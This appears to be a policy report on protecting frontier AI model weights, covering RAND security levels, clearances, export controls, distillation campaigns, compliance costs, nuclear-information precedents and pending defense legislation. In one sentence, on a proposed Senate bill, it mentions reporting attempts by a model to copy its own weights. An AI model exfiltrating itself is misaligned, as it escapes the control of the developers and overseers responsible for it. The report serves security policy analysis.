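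**Defenses against insiders.** An employee who is allowed to use the weights has already passed most of the controls in SP 800-171. SL3 therefore calls for background checks on all employees, extensive screening every six months for those with access to weights, and approval by at least two people for changes to sensitive code. Staff also learn how to report worrying behavior. RAND cites a Defense Department finding that colleagues had noticed such behavior in almost 40% of cases in which an employee was convicted of taking data. This suggests that reporting can help, though in most cases colleagues apparently had nothing to report.

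A developer cannot make up for a weakness in one of these areas by spending more on another. Strong network security will not stop an employee from carrying out a copy, and strict screening will not protect a forgotten copy on a poorly secured server.

### What clearances and classified facilities add

At SL5, RAND calls for protection equivalent to that for Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information, which is intelligence that people with a Top Secret clearance need further approval to see. A company would find it hard to copy two parts of the classified system. Government investigators can check a person against criminal records, foreign contacts and intelligence that no private employer can see. Classified facilities also have established rules for isolated networks, inspections and personal devices, backed by criminal penalties for people who disclose what they learn there.

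Clearances may help even more with know-how than with weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) studied the techniques that developers use to build better models. Between 2012 and 2023, these techniques halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but its techniques are also in documents, messages and researchers' heads, so they can leak in a conversation, which a limit on outgoing data cannot prevent.

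Brass-Gershovich and colleagues defined a parallel set of five levels for this know-how. The top two involve government-standard vetting, separate work areas and restrictions on researchers' travel, and developers may need the government's help to reach them. If a developer protected only the file, a rival state with enough chips might take the techniques instead and train its own model.

Clearances don't guarantee trustworthiness. Ana Montes, a senior analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency with access to highly classified material, spied for Cuba for about 16 years before the FBI arrested her in 2001. RAND also points to severe breaches at several American intelligence agencies, which had far more experience guarding secrets than any AI company. Classified-level protection is only one requirement of SL5.

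Classified systems also get much of their security from being cut off from the internet, which is difficult to do with a commercial AI service. RAND believed in 2024 that standard products and practices could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Giving staff security clearances would not change that. A developer would have to keep the model away from the public or build special hardware that lets questions in and answers out while keeping the weights inside.

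### How secure are the leading developers?

Many developers have promised to protect their weights. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with safety policies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and identifies weight security as an element the policies share. The policies set security goals, which a company may not yet meet.

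In 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's scale to recommend security from about SL2 to about SL4, depending on how dangerous a model's abilities were. It reserved the top of that range for models that could do AI research almost without people. These recommendations do not show what level the company had reached.

Anthropic went further in May 2025, when it announced that it had put its ASL-3 security standard into effect with the release of Claude Opus 4. The company aimed to be highly protected against most attackers trying to steal its weights, but this goal excluded sophisticated insiders and state programs that specifically targeted the company. The goal resembles SL3 for outside attackers but falls short of it for insiders. The new measures included early limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights.

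*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, gives the clearest overall judgment for 2026, describing the security of frontier companies as broadly equivalent to SL3. This is a commentator's assessment, not an audit or a company's own statement. If it is right, the industry has probably improved since 2024, when Nevo and colleagues wrote that frontier developers had not yet fully implemented several urgent measures. These included centralizing copies of the weights, reducing the number of people with access and setting up insider threat programs, all of which belong to SL2 or SL3.

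Attackers may have improved as well. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that the newest models' abilities may now rival those of some of the most sophisticated and best-funded hacking groups. RAND's five classes depend on how many experts an attacker can employ and for how long. A small criminal group with a strong model might now do work that took a much larger team in 2024. If so, SL3 would protect weights less well than it did when RAND defined it.

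There appears to be no published independent audit that places a leading developer on the scale, so outsiders have to rely on company statements, much as the Defense Department relied on contractors' own scores. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared four ways to improve developers' security. Their ratings are judgments based on interviews and on security rules in other industries, such as nuclear power and health care. They expected the least from self-regulation with voluntary government help. They expected only moderate security from requirements tied to federal purchasing, the approach closest to the CUI program, because developers could avoid them by not selling to the government. They thought only mandatory standards enforced by the government could defend against states. Self-regulation was the closest to existing practice,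 because some companies had already made voluntary security commitments, while the other three approaches were illustrations of what the government or the industry could set up.

Few thefts of model weights are publicly known. RAND counts one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In 2023, someone posted Meta's LLaMA online shortly after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that a version of one of its models had leaked, and its chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both companies had given copies to outsiders, so better security on their own servers would probably not have prevented the leaks. Rules for recipients were more relevant, but at least one recipient evidently ignored them.

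No leading American developer appears to have confirmed that hackers stole the weights of one of its closed-weight models. This is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened. According to RAND, most advanced attackers remain inside a network for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that most of the attacks they knew of had never become public.

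### Imitation through a model's answers

A rival can acquire some of a model's abilities without obtaining the weights, by distilling the model through its public service. The rival asks the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. A CUI marking, export classification or secrecy stamp on the weights file does not prevent this, because the developer intentionally sends the answers to customers.

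The best evidence from 2026 is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February). In it, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, in violation of its terms of service and regional access restrictions. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs.

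Both companies compete with the laboratories they accused, and outsiders cannot easily check the figures or confirm who was behind the accounts. The figures also do not show how much the laboratories' models improved. Anthropic acknowledges that distillation is a legitimate technique, but objected to a rival using it without permission.

The accounts in the alleged campaign averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a regular business user might easily produce. A per-account limit strict enough to do much to slow such a campaign would therefore annoy ordinary customers. At SL3, RAND recommends looking for unusual patterns across all users and blocking accounts that appear to be distilling the model, but it regards defenses specific to AI as less reliable than most of its other measures.

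The January 2025 export rule would probably not have covered the campaign even if BIS had enforced it. Its synthetic data provision applied when another model's unpublished output accounted for more than 10% of the new model's training operations. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, training a model with a trillion weights once on all 16 billion tokens would take about 10²³ operations under the rule's formula. That is 1% of a training run of 10²⁵ operations and a thousandth of the rule's threshold of 10²⁶. A model can learn a great deal from relatively few good answers, so the amount of computing is a poor test for imitation.

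Stolen weights are still worth more than answers collected from the model, because the thief gets the whole model, including abilities that nobody thought to ask about. Someone who trains an imitation on those answers needs a reasonably good model to start with, chips to train it and continued access to the original, which the developer can cut off if it detects them.

To prevent imitation, a government or developer has to control who uses the model and watch how they use it. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic restricted use, but people who had already opened thousands of false accounts could easily have claimed to be American. Classification could work if only cleared people on isolated networks saw the answers, but the developer could no longer sell the model to the public.

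## What do these tiers cost compared with security clearances?

The federal government charges about $6,000 to investigate someone for a Top Secret clearance, a small part of what it would cost an AI company to work with only cleared staff. The company would lose more money waiting for clearances, building approved premises and replacing employees who are not citizens. The CUI rules and export controls avoid most of these costs, though both still cost money to follow.

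### The price and the wait

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts most of the government's background investigations and bills the agencies that order them. The table lists the Defense Department's prices from October 2026, which DCSA (2025) announced a year ahead, and the latest average waits for contractor employees, as reported by ClearanceJobs.

| Clearance | Price, including the decision | Opening the case | Investigation | Decision | Total wait |
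|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | $735 | 21 days | 59 days | 117 days | 197 days |
| Top Secret | $6,240 | 20 days | 97 days | 126 days | 243 days |

Inquiries abroad add $990, and an extra interview in a Secret case adds $1,056. Once someone has a clearance, the department pays $94.80 a year for continuous vetting, which runs automated record checks for signs of trouble. The government normally pays these fees for contractors' employees too, so an AI company might never have to pay them.

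Officials now spend longer deciding whether to grant a clearance than investigators spend gathering the facts. The change in the total wait is hard to judge because DCSA used to count only the fastest 90% of cases and now counts all of them. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) puts the wait on the old measure at 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret in the first quarter of fiscal 2026.

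Waits across the whole government are shorter but still well above target. In the second quarter of fiscal 2026, the fastest 90% of cases took 148 days for high-risk positions and 85 for moderate-risk ones, against targets of 75 and 40, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). Older figures are not very reliable. In December 2025 GAO found errors in 86% of the timeliness data it analyzed, and agencies' reported times for 2020 to 2024 were often too short. GAO also found that average waits for a first Top Secret clearance increased from fiscal 2022 to 2025.

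Some people can start sooner. DCSA may grant a citizen temporary access for up to a year if nothing adverse has turned up. Across the government, about 80% of the people agencies vet start work on a preliminary decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). In the third quarter, those decisions took an average of 24 days for high-risk positions. But a preliminary decision does not necessarily let someone see classified information.

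### Who can get a clearance

The citizenship requirement for clearances also excludes permanent residents. The main exception is a Limited Access Authorization. Under the rule for cleared contractors (eCFR), the government may grant one in rare cases when a non-citizen has unusual skills that a specific government contract urgently needs and no suitable citizen is readily available.

The authorization covers a single program, goes no higher than Secret, and excludes intelligence information and nuclear weapons data. The company must first get an export license or an official decision that the person may see the information, according to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*. The employee then goes through the same investigation as an applicant for a Top Secret clearance. A laboratory could perhaps use this for one or two specialists on a defense project, but not to keep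 dozens of foreign researchers or to meet SL5's Top Secret standard.

A company cannot get its staff cleared on its own. A government agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor it and show that it needs classified information for a specific contract, as National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101* explains. The company must keep its requests to the minimum number of employees, and the rule forbids it to build up a "cache of cleared employees". A laboratory that wanted clearances only to protect its own commercial weights could therefore not get them unless the government changed the rules or brought the weights under a classified contract.

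Foreign investors complicate a clearance application, and several leading AI developers have foreign investors. If a foreign shareholder has too few votes to elect a director and no right to a board seat, a board resolution denying it access to classified information may be enough. A foreign investor that effectively controls the company may have to accept a minority of board seats or hand its votes to cleared American citizens.

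DCSA aims to finish vetting 90% of companies within 14 days of receiving their paperwork, and the rest within 30. It is still building the system meant to meet these targets, which do not include the time a company needs to find a sponsor.

### Premises, and the bill for industry

Builders quote from several hundred to more than a thousand dollars per square foot for rooms approved for Top Secret intelligence. Small contractors and universities can avoid this expense by using a provider's classified systems, according to the March 2026 meeting report of NISPPAC (2026), a committee of officials and contractors that advises on industrial security. This might suit a small model, but a developer that trains on tens of thousands of chips would probably have to secure its own data centers.

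There is no good current figure for what classification costs American industry as a whole. ISOO's *2007 Report to the President* put it at $1.26 billion for fiscal 2007 (roughly $2 billion in 2026 prices), compared with $8.65 billion for the government. The industry estimate came from 593 companies that volunteered. ISOO kept publishing cost estimates in later years, but its *2011 Report to the President* warns that they show trends better than exact amounts, because precise accounting would cost too much.

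The figure covers companies that chose classified work, mostly defense contractors with few foreign staff. It omits the effect that would matter most to an AI laboratory, which could no longer assign some work to the people who now do it.

### What CUI costs

The Defense Department estimated the cost of CMMC, its scheme for checking contractors' security, when it published the program's rule in October 2024. These are its estimates for one three-year cycle at Level 2, the level for most CUI.

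| | Small company | Larger company |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | About $37,000 | About $49,000 |
| Outside assessment | About $105,000 | About $118,000 |

About $77,000 of the small company's $105,000 was for the assessment itself. The rest covered preparation, reporting and the yearly statements that the company still complies. While the department's pause lasts, program offices can require only the self-assessment.

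In these estimates, the department left out the largest expense, meeting the 110 requirements in SP 800-171, because contractors were already required to meet them. The FAR Council estimated that expense in January 2025, when it proposed the same requirements for civilian agencies' contractors. It expected a small business to spend about $176,000 in the first year and $104,000 in each later year, and a larger business to spend about $683,000 in the first year and $590,000 in each later year.

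Based on these two sets of figures, three years of CUI compliance with an outside assessment would cost about $490,000 for a small business and $2 million for a larger one. The Defense Department estimated that the 24 extra requirements at Level 3 would cost a small company $2.7 million to set up and $490,000 a year to maintain, and a larger one about $21 million to set up and $4 million a year to maintain.

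An AI developer's costs could easily exceed the Level 2 estimates, because it may have to secure many servers. But a leading laboratory has probably already paid for many of the same protections to guard its own secrets.

### What export control costs

BIS charges no fee for an export license, but the company pays for the staff and lawyers who write the application. For a deemed export, the application describes the technology and the employee's background and immigration status. Employers petitioning for an H-1B work visa already have to state whether the worker will need an export license.

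BIS and the departments that review a license application have 90 days to settle it or send it to the president. In fiscal 2023, BIS took an average of 38 days to process an application and refused about 2% of them. Those figures cover licenses of every kind, so they are a rough guide to deemed exports. They also predate the delays of 2025, when Reuters reported that thousands of applications were stuck in the agency's longest backlog in more than 30 years.

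A short wait for a license doesn't help a company if BIS refuses the application. BIS planned to refuse most applications to send weights to companies from outside its favored countries, and it might have treated applications for employees who needed a license similarly. Nationality rules can also cause a company to lose customers, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026.

### How many AI researchers are not citizens?

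There appears to be no official count of AI researchers in the United States by citizenship, so the best evidence is indirect. MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute, studied researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2022. Among those working at American institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China, 37% in the United States, and the remaining quarter elsewhere.

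The country where someone earned a first degree is a poor proxy for citizenship. Many of the people who studied in China or India have since become US citizens or permanent residents, and some foreign students earn their first degree in the United States. The study is also better evidence about people who publish than about the engineers who run a company's servers.

According to National Science Foundation surveys, people on temporary visas have earned about 60% of computer science doctorates from American universities in recent years, and most of them stay in the country for at least five years. A laboratory that hires mainly new PhD graduates in the field will have a large minority of non-citizens, and perhaps a majority among its younger researchers.

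### A team of 200

Suppose 200 people at a laboratory work with a model's weights, of whom 110 are citizens, 40 are permanent residents and 50 hold work visas. The 45% share of non-citizens seems plausible given the figures above. The table shows how many could work with the weights on the day a new rule took effect, if nobody already had a license or clearance.

| Rule | Could work at once | Could join later | Shut out |
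|---|---|---|---|
| CUI with no limit on foreign nationals | 200 | None left to join | 0 |
| Deemed-export rule, license needed for every country | 150 | Up to 50, with licenses | Anyone BIS refuses |
| CUI marked NOFORN | 110 | None | 90 |
| Top Secret clearance | 0 | Up to 110, after about eight months | 90, and any citizen who fails |

The company would have to screen all 200 people itself under the CUI rules, but it has probably done that already. Under the deemed-export rule, the 50 visa holders could not see the weights until their licenses arrived. If the rule had the exemption that 4E091 gave to American companies' permanent employees, nearly all 50 could keep working with them, apart from recent arrivals such as interns.

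The NOFORN marking excludes as many people as a clearance requirement does, but the government does not investigate the 110 who remain. The 40 permanent residents might return to the work after becoming citizens, and most can apply for citizenship after five years with a green card.

The cost of the delay depends on how much work staff can do while they wait. If each person costs the company $500,000 a year and gets half as much done while waiting, a 243-day wait for 110 Top Secret clearances would cost the company about $18 million. The investigations themselves would cost the government less than $700,000. Waiting for 50 licenses at BIS's 38-day average would cost the company about $1.3 million.

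Approved office space adds to the cost gap. If the company needed 150 square feet of it for each of the 110 citizens, at an extra $500 per square foot, it would pay about $8 million more, not including the cost of securing data centers. It would also have to find other work for 90 people or replace them. Temporary access could shorten the wait for some citizens, but the government decides whether to grant it.

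### Do the cheaper tiers save money by skipping the vetting?

One objection is that these tiers cost less because they leave out the government investigation that makes a clearance valuable. Export controls restrict access by nationality and immigration status, without investigating the people they allow in. For example, the deemed-export rule stops a British engineer on a work visa but admits a U.S. citizen whom a foreign intelligence service has already recruited.

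Vetting turns up things that a company would miss. The Performance Accountability Council reports that continuous vetting keeps producing alerts about matters that neither the employee nor anyone else had reported, but it is less clear how quickly anyone acts on them. Contractors have about 984,000 people enrolled, and industry representatives have complained that the government has no reliable timetable for resolving alerts. ClearanceJobs notes that some people with open alerts still work in trusted positions.

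But the price list suggests that vetting accounts for little of the difference in cost. DCSA charges agencies $4,460 to investigate someone for a high-risk government job that involves no classified information. At that price, investigating all 200 people in the example would cost $892,000, less than a twentieth of the $18 million lost to waiting. DCSA also charges $74 for a quick check on people with foreign connections who need access to Defense Department systems. These services are for federal agencies, so a laboratory could not simply order them. Still, the government can vet people, including non-citizens, without giving them clearances.

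Part of the delay comes from the vetting. An employer can avoid most of that delay by letting people work during the investigation, but any spy among them would have access to the weights for several months.

The citizenship requirement is crude but does some good. Linwei Ding was a permanent resident when he copied Google's files, so a clearance rule would have excluded him before any investigator looked into him. It would also have excluded every other permanent resident at Google, nearly all of whom presumably stole nothing.

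Opponents of strict nationality rules reply that losing skilled people also weakens security. The 90 people in the example would include some who maintain the access controls, review each other's code and fix the model's safeguards. Rozenshtein raised this problem about the June 2026 letter. Those who leave also take their knowledge with them, possibly to a foreign rival.

The classic example is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The government revoked his clearance in 1950 over alleged Communist ties, and after years under restrictions he returned to China in 1955, where he led the development of its ballistic missiles. His expertise was far more useful to China than any single document he could have stolen. This is only one case, and most people who lose access to a project probably change jobs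 without leaving the country.

The strength of this reply depends on how many people a rule covers. If the laboratory in the example followed RAND's limit of 50 people with direct access to the weights, it could fill those places from its 110 citizens, and the other 150 people could keep using the model through software that doesn't give them access to the file. It would lose some specialists whose tools need full access, but far fewer than 90 people. A rule that covers every use of the model, as the June 2026 letter did, would harm the laboratory much more because it would also bar foreign staff from ordinary work, including people who could never have copied the weights.

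## Could a tier be designed for model weights without clearances?

U.S. nuclear law has protected sensitive unclassified information without requiring security clearances for more than forty years. In 1980 Congress created Safeguards Information, which covers the security details of civilian nuclear plants. A year later it created Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI) for the Energy Department's own nuclear work. The two categories have separate sections of the Atomic Energy Act and differ in whether they cover information owned by a private company.

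### Safeguards Information

Safeguards Information includes a nuclear plant's alarm layouts, the size and plans of its guard force, and the location of equipment vital to its safety. Much of this belongs to the private company that runs the plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, can impose protection requirements by regulation or order on "any person who produces, receives, or acquires" the information. A company's own documents on its own computers can therefore qualify as Safeguards Information, unlike under the CUI program.

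People who want access must need the information for their work and pass an FBI fingerprint check for a criminal record. The company also reviews their job history, education and references, then itself decides whether they are trustworthy. Citizenship is not required. Under eCFR's *Requirements for criminal history records checks*, the company may not reject someone solely for an arrest more than a year old with no recorded outcome.

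The storage rules in eCFR's *Protection of Safeguards Information* are stricter than SP 800-171 in a way that matters for weights, because they prohibit keeping the information on a computer connected to a network that unauthorized people can reach. The NRC can fine anyone who breaks the rules, whether or not they hold a license. A willful violation is a crime that carries up to two years in prison, or up to twenty if the offender meant to harm the United States or help a foreign country.

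The rules have expanded to cover more companies. Until Congress widened the NRC's power in 2005, the agency could require fingerprinting only by companies that held or sought a license to operate a power reactor, as the NRC explained when it revised the rules in 2008. Now even companies that have just told the NRC they intend to apply for a license or product approval must submit fingerprints, according to the regulation on FindLaw. NRC's *Order Imposing Safeguards Information Protection Requirements* (2008) bound companies that held certificates under the agency's rules for storing spent nuclear fuel and expected to receive Safeguards Information soon. The order took effect immediately, without a new regulation.

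This history shows that private companies can work under such a regime and that a regulator can extend it quickly. It is poor evidence that the rules stop spies, because there appears to be no published measure of how often outsiders have obtained Safeguards Information, and a foreign intelligence service that had copied a guard plan would want to keep that secret.

### Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information

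UCNI covers the design and security of the Energy Department's nuclear facilities, and some declassified weapons information. Its rules bind the contractors that run the department's laboratories and factories, and anyone else who gains access to the information. Like the CUI program, though, it applies only to government information, so it would not cover weights that a company trained for itself.

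The vetting is lighter than for Safeguards Information. The Department of Energy (2022) regulation separates routine access, for people such as federal employees and contractors who need the information for official work, from limited access, which others must request. Routine access does not require fingerprints. Holders may also copy a document without asking the office that wrote it, as long as they make no more copies than the work requires, a rule that is reasonable for a blueprint but lax for a weights file.

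The penalties are stronger. The Department of Energy (2024) can fine anyone who violates a UCNI security requirement, and the criminal penalties are the same as for Safeguards Information. The energy secretary can also issue a compliance order to someone who has broken no rule but has created a risk of disclosure. A similar power over AI developers would let an agency act on a badly protected server before anyone stole the weights.

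There is little public evidence of results here too, and the main lesson comes from the drafting of the rules. The Department of Energy's first proposal, in 1983, drew objections from universities and librarians, who feared the rules would restrict material already on open shelves. The department rewrote them before issuing a final version in 1985. It amended the regulation again in *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* (2008), partly to clarify which information the regulation covers.

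### The AI security section of the 2026 defense act

Congress has ordered something similar for AI that the Defense Department buys. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the defense secretary to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for AI systems, then to bind contractors to it through the department's purchasing rules. The full text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), covers theft, tampering, poisoned training data and insider threats.

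The strictest requirements must provide protection "similar" to that given to national security systems, a legal class that includes computers used for intelligence, weapons and command of military forces. Some national security systems are unclassified, so Congress did not necessarily mean that everyone who works on a model covered by the requirements would need a clearance.

Section 1513 also has a broader definition of what it protects than the CUI program does. It covers any AI system that the department acquires and "all associated components", including weights, source code and training data. If the department buys access to a commercial model, the developer's main copy of the weights might count as a component. But the secretary must tailor the requirements narrowly to what each contractor develops, stores or hosts, so a developer could argue that they apply only to the copy that serves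 the department.

The secretary had to report progress to Congress by 16 June 2026, but the act sets no deadline for the framework, as Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI* points out. CMMC began with a similar provision in the fiscal 2020 act and took almost six years to appear in contracts. As of November 2026 the department does not appear to have published the AI framework or a contract clause to enforce it.

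Two decisions by the department made quick progress less likely. In a January memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department that "speed wins". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, contrast this with the act, which directs the secretary to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. They expect that Congress may have to press the department to take the security side seriously. In July the department suspended the second phase of CMMC, the program that section 1513 directs it to build on. The pause did not repeal the section, and the department could write separate rules for AI, but the government currently has little capacity to check whether contractors follow them.

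A neighboring provision, section 1512, required a review of how the department secures its AI systems, with findings due by 31 August, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. The review could identify gaps a framework should close, but it does not bind developers.

### NIST's overlays

A framework under section 1513 would probably borrow from NIST's security publications, because the act directs the department to draw on them. NIST derived SP 800-171 from SP 800-53, its main catalog of security controls for federal systems. An overlay selects controls from that catalog and adapts them to a particular use.

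NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) describes plans for five overlays. Four are for organizations that use generative models, predictive models, a single AI agent or several agents together. The fifth, for developers, is the most relevant here. NIST lists model weights among the components the overlays address. The SP 800-53 catalog already includes two-person approval for sensitive actions, which the Defense Department left out of CMMC, so a developer overlay could be more useful for protecting weights than the rules contractors follow now.

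Progress has been slow. NIST had planned to issue the first public draft early in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. In January it instead published an outline, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), with comments due on 13 February. The outline covers predictive AI, such as models that classify or forecast, not the general-purpose models a foreign government would most want. When NIST renamed the project in October 2026, the January outline was still the newest document on the project's page.

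The overlays will also be optional. NIST tells organizations to borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as suit them. A developer would have to follow the overlays only if an agency contract or an act of Congress required it.

### What might follow in the next defense act

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the fiscal 2027 act on 4 June by 44 votes to 12. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* describes two AI provisions: a program to track AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department and a framework to put new models into use faster. Neither would set a security standard for developers' weights. An amendment in U.S. Congress records, apparently meant for the Senate's version, would promote collaboration between government and industry on AI security risks.

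Two other Senate bills would go further, though only by requiring reports. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, would put a reporting clause in contracts with developers of frontier models. Developers would have to report theft or attempted theft of weights within 72 hours of discovering it, including attempts by a model to copy its own weights. The clause would apply to models the contractor "developed, trained, fine-tuned, hosted, or provided", apparently including ones the department had not bought. It would explicitly cover insiders, whom the existing defense clause may miss.

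In October Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks proposed a second bill, for companies with defense AI deals worth at least $100 million. These companies would have to tell the department who has access to their weights and how they protect their models, and certify every 90 days that the information is still accurate. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the bill's security guidance would be voluntary. A company could therefore report weak security and still comply.

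None of this was law by mid-November. The House and Senate had not yet agreed on the fiscal 2027 act, and the midterm elections had made its prospects uncertain, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

### Binding developers that do not work for the government

**Contracts.** A contract can protect weights the government doesn't own without new legal authority over private information, because the developer agrees to the terms. But it binds only developers that sell to the government. Vincent reports that in May 2026 the Defense Department signed agreements with eight technology companies and left out Anthropic after a dispute over military uses of its models. A month later, Commerce treated two of Anthropic's models as dangerous enough to control by letter, but a clause in the defense agreements would not have bound the company.

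The government may also use its contracts for other purposes. A June 2026 presidential memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policies, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026). It also calls for clauses barring companies from disabling or materially changing AI systems the government relies on. A developer might accept a security standard but refuse to sell on those terms.

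BIS can attach conditions to an export license, and the 2025 rule set similar conditions for overseas data centers. Such conditions can apply to privately owned weights, but few transfers need a license now that 4E091 is gone. Restoring the entry would let BIS set conditions again, though probably only for copies abroad.

Congress could instead require a license to train or release the most capable models, as it does for operating a reactor. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed such a system in 2023. Licensing would let the government inspect security directly, but it would also give officials a say in whether a company could develop or sell a product.

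Congress could pass a law modeled on Safeguards Information that imposes security duties directly on whoever holds the weights, without requiring a license. Its broad power over interstate commerce should cover companies that sell AI services nationwide. Existing executive powers go less far. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilization, to require developers of powerful models to report who held their weights and how they protected them. The order did not set a minimum security standard, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

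California has passed a milder law for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as 4E091. Since January 2026 the largest developers have had to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. However, each developer writes its own standard and must report stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury. Basumallik and colleagues note that the next defense act could also include another attempt to override state AI laws.

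### The encryption cases

A rule about weights might also restrict speech. The closest precedents date from the 1990s, when the government required a license to export strong encryption software and treated posting it online as an export.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and a paper explaining it. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one in his favor. It held that programmers use source code to express ideas, and that the export licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, a rule requiring official permission before someone speaks. The system gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and allowed no effective court review. The panel stressed that it was not ruling on all software. Later that year the full court agreed to rehear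 the case and withdrew the opinion. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. A trial judge ruled against him because code makes a machine do something. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit disagreed and held that the First Amendment protects source code, which it compared to a musical score that most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. It also held that the government could regulate what code does if the rule served a substantial interest and restricted no more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back to the trial judge without striking down the export rules.

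Weights fit this reasoning less well than source code. People don't write them by hand or learn ideas by reading a trillion numbers, so a court could treat them more like a finished machine. But researchers publish weights so that others can study them, which is a better argument for protection than comparing them to a score. The question is still open, as Vagle argued it was for licensing.

The kind of rule matters more than the answer to that question. Bernstein and Junger both wanted to publish their code, but a developer that keeps its weights secret for commercial reasons is not trying to say anything with them, so a duty to store them securely barely affects its speech. A ban on releasing open weights would raise the free-speech problem directly, especially if officials could refuse permission with no deadline for deciding and no court review.

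| Means | Can it cover weights the developer owns? | Risk under the First Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Defense contract | Yes, if the developer agrees to sell | Low for security terms |
| Condition in an export license | Only for transfers that need a license | Low if published weights are exempt |
| License to train or release a model | Yes, under a new statute | High if the license can block publication |
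| Statute with security duties | Yes | Low for storage rules, higher for bans on disclosure |

Safeguards Information would be a risky template under the First Amendment because its restrictions extend to anyone who receives the information. For weights, that could include a researcher who downloaded a leaked file or a journalist who wrote about it. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast an illegal recording he had no part in making. A statute could avoid much of this risk by limiting its duties to developers, their staff and the companies that store weights for them.

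### Too weak for spies, too broad for business

Critics who worry about foreign governments would say that a fingerprint check addresses the wrong threat, because it finds people with criminal records and a foreign intelligence service would rather recruit someone without one. The FBI may find almost nothing on an employee who grew up abroad. Fingerprinting also falls far short of the vetting RAND expects at SL5.

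This criticism is right about the highest threat, but a tier without clearances could require more than fingerprint checks. If a developer limited direct access to weights to 50 people, background investigations like those for high-risk federal jobs would cost about $223,000 at the price the government charges its own agencies. A statute could also require protections that don't depend on trusting anyone, such as limits on outgoing data.

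The commercial objection is that an AI developer can't lock its weights away and stay in business, whereas a power company can lock its guard plan in a cabinet and still sell electricity. The developer has to load its weights onto thousands of servers, many owned by cloud companies, and would lose most of its business if it had to disconnect those servers. A broad rule would require vetting at every one of those companies. The Gillibrand bill also lets the defense secretary designate frontier models without a fixed threshold. Safeguards Information rules expanded from reactor operators to suppliers, which suggests that coverage, once established, is more likely to widen than to shrink.

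Congress anticipated some of this in 1980, when it told the NRC to apply only the minimum restrictions needed to protect public safety and national security. A statute on weights could include the same instruction and exempt open models, small developers and people who can use a model but not copy it. Such a law would cover far fewer workers, but it would leave developers' training techniques unprotected.
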